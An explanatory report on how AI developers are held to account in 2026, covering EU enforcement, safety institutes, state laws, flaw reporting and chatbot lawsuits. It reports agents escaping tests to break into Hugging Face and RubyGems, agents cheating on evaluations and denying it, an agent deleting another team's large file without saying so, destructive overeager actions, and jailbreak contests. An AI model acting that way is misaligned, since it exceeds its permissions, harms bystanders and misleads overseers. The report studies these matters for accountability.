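The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties to evaluate models and reduce risks, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, so a software firm that finds a fault in its supplier's model can now at least tell a regulator.

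By then, attention had turned to the Hugging Face breach and to an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

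A Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing their replies. Four months after gaining its powers, it has announced no finding, order or fine against either company.

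A failure to report an incident may be easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, because proving it takes much less technical work. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI could still dispute whether this met the Act's definition of a serious incident.

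### Does the research exemption cover an escaped agent?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release still applies once a model escapes its test environment.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the EU AI Act does not cover AI agents that escape during development. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In his view, nobody who wrote the law foresaw such escapes, and it is a stretch to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service.

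An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. It also told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run.

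The exemption's wording doesn't settle the matter. It excludes "testing in real world conditions", which seems to help the Commission, but the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose to gather data. An accidental break-in fits that definition poorly. The Commission's case would be stronger for any model that was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, and Stan describes one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach as OpenAI's flagship. The companies might also argue that the breaches happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce duties that already applied to them.

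Scannell's reading of the text is more natural, but the Commission's makes more sense as policy because it would exempt contained experiments and cover those that harm someone outside. If Scannell is right, developers could run their riskiest tests with no duties under the Act until they decided to sell the model.

Even if the Commission wins the argument, its strongest remedy, recalling a model, may be of little use. A recall does nothing if the company never released the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators specify what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has solved the safety problem.

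### What the British and American institutes do

The UK AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology and hacking, and tries to break through developers' safeguards. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, sometimes before release. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had given the institute unreleased prototypes and helpful-only versions of its models to test its biological safeguards, and that it had fixed some of the weaknesses the institute found.

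The American equivalent opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department and focuses on national security risks such as hacking. In 2025 it found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent, which OpenAI says it fixed within one business day. It has also evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it could do without an agreement because anyone can download them.

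These examples show that a developer may give a government institute deep access and act quickly on what it finds. But neither institute can demand access to a closed model, delay its launch or order a fix. An institute that annoys a developer could lose its early access, just as METR could, although a government has other ways to pressure a company.

Officials at the American centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the centre as tiny, with no permanent leader, and says it has stopped publishing its research. Adan and colleagues require an evaluator to use its own judgement and publish freely, and by that standard it would be hard to call the centre independent now.

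### The White House's voluntary tests

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up voluntary tests of how well the most advanced models can hack. Participating developers can give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model, according to Cailian Press's *白宫将于周二会晤AI巨头* (2026). The Treasury and two security agencies were to develop the benchmarks. The administration settled the details in August, but a White House official did not immediately explain how it would measure or report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

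The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since a developer could train its model on them and an attacker could learn from them. But this doesn't justify hiding the whole framework. The government could say which models it had tested, for how long, and whether any had crossed a threshold without revealing the questions. Currently, a hospital or bank choosing a model can't tell whether the government has tested it or what it found. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

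The federal government has some powers to compel companies. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Anthropic disputed the reasons but took both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The ban on foreign access was no longer fully in force by September, when ENISA was testing Mythos 5.

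That order used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. They can remove a model from the market overnight, but they are poorly suited to a chatbot that gives Americans bad medical advice. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has a milder power. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas, for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. The United States has both voluntary tests and compulsory orders, but no published rule specifies which test results would lead to which orders.

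### "Trust but verify" in the states

California's SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 tries to avoid both problems by producing evidence for later laws. It lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they do, and gives officials some means of checking.

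The main disclosure is the safety framework, which large developers must publish and follow. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the framework must explain, among other things, how the company reviews risks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house, how it uses third parties, how it protects unreleased weights, and when it will update the framework. The New York and Illinois laws require similar frameworks.

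Officials can check a company's claims against incident reports, but these cover only a few severe events. They depend on employees to reveal most other broken promises. Suppose a company's framework promises a biological-weapons test before extensive internal use of a new model, and a manager skips the test to save a week. Outsiders would see no sign of this, and the people most likely to know are those who would have run the test. California bans retaliation against employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, the protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so an engineer from another team who heard about the skipped test might not qualify.

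State attorneys general enforce the laws. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risks, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. These are small sums for the largest developers. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and its maximum fine in the EU would be several hundred times that amount. A public lawsuit might worry such a company more than the penalty, especially if it were about to sell shares.

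Ziosi and colleagues name three early choices that will shape how well the approach works:

The laws use training compute and revenue to decide which companies to cover. Both are easy to measure but only roughly indicate danger, and a small company that found a way to train a capable model with less compute could escape the strictest duties.

Vague promises in a company's safety framework are hard to enforce, but if officials require great detail, the company may have to keep using an outdated test because the framework names it, or rewrite the framework every few months.

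Someone has to decide quickly which incident reports need urgent action and which matter only as part of a pattern. That requires technical staff who could earn far more at the companies they oversee.

The Carnegie report also recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation, make sure officials hear about enough serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step". Its writers know the subject well, but some are involved in it. One now works at the California agency that receives incident reports, and another works at Anthropic.

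Present laws do much more to make companies publish claims than to help anyone check them. Under SB 53, no California agency can demand access to a model or run its own tests to see whether a framework's conclusions are right. The report overstates what these laws allow when it says that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims.

### Which tests should public bodies run?

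Even with more access, governments should not necessarily run every test. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues propose nine criteria for deciding who should develop a test. They apply the criteria first to identify who is able to develop it, then to choose the most suitable candidate. A public institute could do the work alone, hire experts to help, fund an independent group, or leave it to the AI company.

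The criteria include expertise, access to secret information, urgency, conflicts of interest, access to the model, and cost. They sometimes conflict. For example, the company usually has the best access and can often test the model cheaply, but it also gains the most from a favourable result. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research on nine other auditing regimes, in which public bodies tended to do more where risks were high and information was sensitive. However, too much public involvement can make testing inefficient.

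The criteria are about developing tests, but most also help decide who should run those tests. Applying them leads to different answers for biological weapons and for advice to people in distress.

| Criterion | Biological-weapons tests | Advice to distressed users |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Virologists and weapons specialists, some in government | Clinicians, crisis-line staff and people who have been in distress |
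| Sensitive information | Some classified | Private conversations |
| Conflict of interest | Strangers could bear almost all of the harm | Safer replies may be less popular with users |
| Access needed | Versions without safeguards; sometimes the weights | The finished product and samples of real use |
| Main cost | Specialists and laboratory studies | Clinicians' time, in many languages |

*Biological weapons.* A public institute should develop and run the most sensitive tests itself. It can use classified knowledge, keep the questions away from developers who might train on them, and judge the results without a commercial interest in them. But Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating the need for secrecy. Many useful tests check whether a model can help with ordinary problems, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, and university biologists can write these without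 a security clearance.

Developers should still run the ordinary tests on every new version, because they can run them daily and an institute can't. The institute would repeat a sample of these tests to check that developers report the results honestly. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the institute also needs to train a copy of the model to stop it refusing harmful requests, since attackers will be able to do the same.

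A government has less reason to run its own tests of how models respond to distressed users. Most of the necessary expertise is outside security agencies, and many people would be horrified to learn that officials were reading their conversations about suicide. The tests are also urgent because so many people have these conversations, and Thurnherr and colleagues would give urgent tests to whoever can develop them fastest.

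The developer has a large practical advantage because bad replies are hard to find. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal intent. If the model answered 1% of those badly, a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 random messages to find one bad reply, but only about 100 if given just the messages that showed such signs. Only the developer, or whoever hosts the model, can pick out those messages, and an outside evaluator would have to check that the classifier used to select them didn't miss the worst ones.

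The company that develops a model shouldn't also decide what counts as a good reply. Users liked GPT-4o's sycophantic update, so a company that judged replies by their popularity could count a harmful one as a success. A public health body could instead ask clinicians and former patients to write the standard, and pay an independent group to test each product with invented conversations the developer had never seen. It could also set the pass mark before any company reported its results, so that no developer could argue for a target it had already met.

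## What can users, independent researchers and the public do?

Most people who find faults in AI models have not been asked to test them, unlike public institutes and hired auditors. Users come across faults while trying to do something else. Independent researchers look for them on their own initiative, usually through the same website or API as any other customer. The public, which includes both groups as well as people who have never used a chatbot, acts as a judge. In Bovens's terms, it is a social forum to which developers and governments have to justify what they did with the evidence.

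### What only users know

A log can record that an agent deleted a folder, but often only the user knows they wanted to keep it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects complaints of this kind from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and from the forums Hacker News and LessWrong. The published collection has 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving. In 43% of them the agent was overeager, which roughly means it did more than the user asked. Another common category, destructive actions, has 622 reports. The project rates 121 reports as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 1,468 as causing no real damage.

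Nobody has verified these reports, and a language model sorted them into categories. People who post on these sites also tend to be technical, so the collection reveals little about patients or job applicants. But 622 complaints about destructive behaviour give developers plenty to investigate.

Users miss a lot too, and the model may not help them notice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, models did not acknowledge that they were cheating, and fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them. Asking an agent whether it did the job properly is therefore a poor check.

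### How a report reaches someone who can fix the flaw

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) that works on four companies' chatbots. This is realistic, since *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites research in which jailbreaks for one model also worked on many others. All four developers need to know, and the firms that build on their models might too.

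In 2024 there was no settled procedure for reporting flaws in AI models. At a workshop that year, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that security testers have rules about whom to tell about a software flaw and when, but that his own process for AI flaws was more or less to write a paper and post it online (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

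Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and there was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors. If a researcher found a jailbreak that worked on four companies' models and told only one company, the other three companies' models would probably stay vulnerable.

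An earlier paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure for passing reports on. FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting system that Longpre and colleagues then built, attempts the first and last of these. A report goes through these steps:

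1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual abuse material of children. In the last case the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.
2. The answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can fill about 30. The core fields cover the system, the type of flaw, what happened and what the impact was.
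3. The reporter can add details that help a developer investigate, such as a session number for finding the log, steps to reproduce the flaw, and any plans to publish it.
4. The software suggests recipients based on the models involved. The reporter can send the same report to several developers, agencies and databases, or just download it. By default FLARE-AI stores nothing, which avoids creating a central hoard of unrepaired flaws for attackers to steal.

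The developer then has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity, fix it and test the fix. Reproducing it can be difficult because a model's answers vary. If a flaw appears in one try out of ten, a developer who tries five times has a 59% chance of missing it and might close the report. A useful report therefore includes a rate, such as "6 of 60 tries", and the exact version of the model.

So far there is more evidence that people can use FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, than that it gets flaws fixed. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some of the security researchers among them used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. They had trouble with unclear terms and with questions that had no "unknown" option, and the team then fixed both problems. People filing reports wanted a short form, while those who would receive the reports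 wanted more detail. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

A contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in 2024 tested more of the process. Participants received a description of what the model was meant to do, submitted reports with statistical evidence, and could take disputes to an independent panel. Longpre and colleagues think it showed that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. However, a researcher who emails a developer in the week of a launch doesn't have the contest's agreed rules or a panel to enforce them. Even if FLARE-AI delivers the email to the right address, it can't make anyone act on it.

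### What bug bounties pay for

Software companies have long used bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Forty percent of the companies ran a bug bounty, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws in their policies. Among companies that make models, only 8% lacked a channel.

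The policies that did mention AI flaws often did so to exclude them.

| Type of flaw | Mentions in policies | Of these, eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 10 | 9 |
| Prompt injection (instructions slipped into a model's input) | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 7 | 1 |

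Companies were most willing to hear about flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data, and least willing to hear about models giving users false information. They had some decent reasons. Google pointed out that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Meta excluded problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. A bounty works best when both sides can agree that a flaw exists and has been fixed, and models make up facts too often for a company to pay for each report.

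The excluded flaws resemble the harms that reach the public. Piao and colleagues linked 320 public incidents to companies in their sample and found that most concerned the safety of a model's content, while the companies' policies focused on technical attacks. Some companies handle these problems separately. Google has a channel for abuse risks, and Anthropic has offered bounties for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. But if somebody noticed a health chatbot leaving out the crisis line number, its maker's bounty programme might well not accept the report.

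Systems for reporting flaws are better established for ordinary software, partly because governments have required them. US civilian agencies must have a policy for receiving reports of security flaws, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a process for handling them. A company could meet such a requirement and still give users no way to report dangerous medical advice from an AI model.

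### Terms of service and safe harbours

Researchers have to try to break a safeguard to test it, but developers' terms of service often forbid this. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The terms for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not let researchers jailbreak the models, even to assess threats to US national security. Researchers who did so anyway risked losing their accounts before they could finish the study, or possibly being sued.

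It is unclear how much research this has prevented, because abandoned studies leave no record. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, told the 2024 workshop that examples of deterred research would help the case for legal protection, which suggests that advocates had few. Still, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that year asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith.

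Security researchers in the United States already have some protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against charging people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The Copyright Office also allows limited research on protected systems. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the Justice Department's policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. Someone who measures racial bias or bad medical advice, for example, isn't looking for a security hole. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account.

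HackerOne (2026) introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement.

The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a hospital adopted the safe harbour for a chatbot built on another company's model, it could not excuse a researcher from that company's terms. The researcher would need a matching promise from the model's developer.

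Safe-harbour clauses are otherwise fairly rare. Piao and colleagues found that only 48 of 264 companies had policies that mentioned AI flaws, and 67% of those policies, or about 32, included some form of safe harbour. Some of these clauses may protect only security research.

Developers have good reason to attach conditions to a safe harbour, because a person extracting instructions for a nerve agent looks the same in the logs whether they plan to report the flaw or use it. Anthropic's disclosure policy requires researchers to do only what is needed to prove a flaw exists, and not to tell anyone else about it without notice from the company. The company says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. That is reasonable as long as the company can't keep extending the delay, so a safe harbour should set a date after which the researcher may publish.

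A developer could also ask researchers to register their accounts in advance, which would help it distinguish them from criminals. But the developer would then know which accounts to treat carefully, so their results might not reflect what ordinary users get.

### A public ranking of cheating

Independent testing is more useful to buyers if someone collects the results in one place. On 1 December 2026 the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, including ones for resistance to misuse for chemical weapons, sycophancy, and how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

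*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test, in which Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

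The table shows six of the 20 models. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
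| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is much too large to be luck. A business choosing an agent to work unsupervised on its files would have good reason to avoid the last two models, or at least to ask their developers for an explanation. The three Google models also show that a developer's name is a poor guide to how any particular model will behave. Small differences mean much less. GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, scored 1.1%, and its gap from Astra would amount to three cases of cheating in 1,000 runs.

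Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it can hide large differences between them. A model that cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating than the score suggests. Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating was widespread, since it must have cheated in at least 16 of the scenarios to reach 62.8%.

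Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes the scores harder to inflate but means buyers can't check whether the scenarios are fair or resemble their own work. Buyers therefore have to trust Gray Swan, which may want to sell to some of the companies it ranks. Gray Swan publishes its methods and an independence policy, but a similar result from another tester on different tasks would be more reassuring.

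The cheating score also has little to do with many other dangers. An agent that never cheats could still give dangerous advice about ibuprofen, and a company's own instructions and tools could change how the model behaves. A patient usually can't act on the ranking, because the hospital or its supplier chose the model. Deployers are best placed to use the ranking, because they can pick a few models from it and then test those on their own tasks.

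Gray Swan finds many of its attacks through public contests. In one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got past their safeguards 157,308 times. Few developers could hire that many testers. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once, so a small team's failure to break a model is weak evidence that others can't.

### Do users share responsibility for safety?

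Developers can fairly say that users decide what to do with an answer. A lawyer who files a brief without checking its citations has neglected a duty that predates chatbots. Someone who jailbreaks a model to plan an attack is responsible for the attack. Users also know things that nobody else does, such as whether they take blood thinners, and they are sometimes the only people who could catch a mistake in time.

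However, people can fairly be held accountable for a risk only to the extent that they could have known about it and acted on it. Users of ChatGPT in April 2025 could not have known that an update had made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and they could not have fixed it. They could have stopped using it, but people have little reason to leave a model that flatters them. The lawyer is in a much stronger position than a person in distress at three in the morning, because the lawyer has professional training, a database of real cases and time to look them up.

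Terms of service leave users with the risk of wrong answers but give them little help in judging it. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's terms disclaim any warranty of accuracy or reliability. Some disclaimer is reasonable, since no company could guarantee every answer, but a general warning that the model may be wrong doesn't tell users how often it is wrong, or about what. An outside researcher who tried to measure this might also be breaking the company's terms.

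Consent is a further difficulty. A person who joins a medical trial hears about the risks, agrees to them and can withdraw. A/B tests like the one OpenAI ran for its GPT-4o update are also trials on people, but many users may not realise they are taking part. Requiring consent for every change would be a mistake, because people would click through the notices unread, and a developer that gave up staged releases to avoid asking would expose everyone to a fault at once. Changes to how a model treats people in crisis deserve more care than cosmetic ones, so for those a developer could tell users which version they have, explain what is different and let them stay on the old one during the trial.

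Users cannot consent on behalf of bystanders. Hugging Face did not agree to OpenAI's hacking test, and a job applicant doesn't choose the model that ranks their CV. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* contrasts AI with seat belts, which let individuals greatly reduce their own risk. Once AI systems are widely used, nobody can opt out of their effects on society. Bystanders have to rely on whoever controls the system, so a developer cannot fulfil its duty to them by warning its customers.

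Users have a limited share of the responsibility. They should answer for deliberate misuse and for ignoring specific warnings that they could understand and act on. It makes no sense to hold them responsible for a failure rate that the developer never told them about.

### Whom does the public want in charge?

Bystanders and users can still influence developers through elections, complaints and bad publicity. It is harder to establish how they would use that influence, because survey questions about AI often measure mood. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a 2023 survey that asked 1,500 Californians how they felt about generative AI. While 31% chose "worried" and 17% "pessimistic", 27% chose "optimistic" and 11% "excited". Respondents were more hopeful about science and health care than about jobs, national security and social stability.

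More respondents were worried than hopeful, by 48% to 38%, but these answers don't show whom they wanted to oversee AI. A worried person might favour a federal regulator, independent testers or a ban. An optimist might want strict inspections too. The survey also predates the agent break-ins of 2026, which may have changed some people's views.

A survey of whom people trust would have to list the candidates, such as developers, outside evaluators, state officials and federal agencies. It should also cover each task separately, since someone might want companies to run the tests but not to decide whether the results are good enough. And it should include a drawback of oversight, such as waiting six months longer for a new model, because almost anyone will agree to oversight that has no drawbacks.

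Even a well-designed survey could not settle whether a particular safeguard works. In a 1984 Washington Post poll, 65% of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. The US road safety agency estimates that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades.

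## Can courts and insurers hold anyone to account after harm?

Unlike public opinion, a court can make a developer compensate people, hand over documents and answer questions under oath. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance*, the NTIA report in favor of shared accountability, presents evaluations as an input to this process. Its chapter *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024) lists liability rules alongside regulation and market rewards as ways to attach consequences to test results.

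### Negligence and strict liability

Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, so the company can defend itself with a record of reasonable testing. Under strict product liability, the maker has to pay damages if a defect caused the injury, however carefully it tested the product.

That doesn't make the maker pay for every injury. A kitchen knife isn't defective just because it can cut someone. California courts treat a design as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The maker has to prove that the benefits are greater, and its own evaluations may be its best evidence. A maker can also be strictly liable for failing to warn users of a risk, but in California only if somebody knew or could have known about the risk at the time.

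The two rules give a developer different reasons to spend money on evaluation. Suppose it can choose among four evaluation budgets, and each increase finds more faults but with diminishing returns. Suppose also that courts would regard every remaining fault as a defect and $5 million of evaluation as reasonable care. The table shows the developer's expected cost, including evaluation and compensation, in millions of dollars.

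| Spending on evaluation | Expected harm to users | Cost under strict liability | Cost under negligence | Strict liability, if victims recover a quarter of the harm | Negligence, if victims recover a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 22 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 12 | 17 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 19 | 10 | 12.25 | 10 |

If victims recover everything the law allows, the developer's cheapest choice is to spend $5 million under either rule. But under negligence it then owes nothing, and users bear the remaining $12 million of harm.

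Now suppose the company thinks of a new test, perhaps for sycophancy, that would cost another $1 million and reduce the harm from $12 million to $9 million. Under strict liability, running the test saves the company $2 million. Under negligence, the company has already met the standard, so the test only adds to its costs. Strict liability therefore gives companies more reason to look for failures that nobody else is measuring.

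Strict liability works less well when most harm goes uncompensated. If victims recover only a quarter of their losses, a strictly liable developer minimizes its own costs by spending $2 million on evaluation. Under negligence it still spends $5 million, because spending less would expose it to claims it could otherwise defeat. Negligence has this advantage only if courts know what reasonable evaluation looks like. If courts accepted $2 million because the rest of the industry spent that much, the developer would spend $2 million, and users would suffer $20 million of harm.

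Negligence law can also discourage a company from looking for faults, because if a test finds a danger and executives ignore it, the result is damaging evidence. Not testing is risky too, but it leaves fewer records.

Plaintiffs can plead more than one theory of liability at the outset. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence.

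### The chatbot cases

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead, including the wrongful death claim, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The judge also allowed claims against Google, including one that it was liable as the maker of a component of the app. A developer could therefore face a product claim over a chatbot another company sells, although this ruling decided only that the claim could proceed.

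In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas (Associated Press, 2026). The filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026).

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. According to a commentary from AEI, an American think tank, OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him to crisis lines, people he trusted and other help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and say something harmful in the next.

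Similar suits followed. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them so that one judge could handle their common questions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Lebanese family's 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, died in April 2026. The family alleges that he told ChatGPT he was thinking of suicide and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

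Some cases involve harm to people other than the user. A federal judge has allowed *Lyons v. OpenAI*, about a murder-suicide, to proceed alongside a related state case (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). In another federal case, over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

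By late October, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), which reviewed federal dockets and the websites of attorneys general.

State attorneys general have taken a somewhat easier route. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the new suits mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. A state can often win a deception case without proving that the product caused a particular person's death. It must still show that the claims were misleading, so OpenAI's internal test results are highly relevant. The complaints also accuse OpenAI of rushing releases without enough safety testing, and Iowa's complaint includes a separate count about how the company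 tested autonomous agents.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability generally applies to products and not to services, so it matters a great deal whether a chatbot is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. The families say they are challenging design decisions, such as making a chatbot emotionally intimate, as someone might challenge the design of a car.

Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that strict liability covers tangible goods, not software. The judge rejected this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) reads the ruling as treating the app as a product when the alleged defect lies in its design, but not when it lies in the ideas or expression within it. On that reading, a missing age check would count as a matter of design. A chatbot's praise for a suicidal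 plan is harder to classify, because the words are expression but the tendency to write them comes from training. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) argues more cautiously that *Garcia* left the product question open and settled before the court reached the merits. This is the safer reading because a judge who refuses to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and a federal trial court in Florida can't bind California courts. National Law Review describes American rulings on the product question as split.

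Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes a trend towards the families' position, since courts had already applied similar reasoning to addictive features of social media. If the trend continues, developers will have trouble arguing that a chatbot is entirely outside product law, though they may still defeat claims about particular answers.

### Can plaintiffs use a developer's own test results?

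American plaintiffs can demand relevant documents from defendants before trial, a process called discovery. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the families suing OpenAI will ask for its internal safety evaluations and red-teaming records. None of the chatbot rulings described above decided whether a jury may see such documents.

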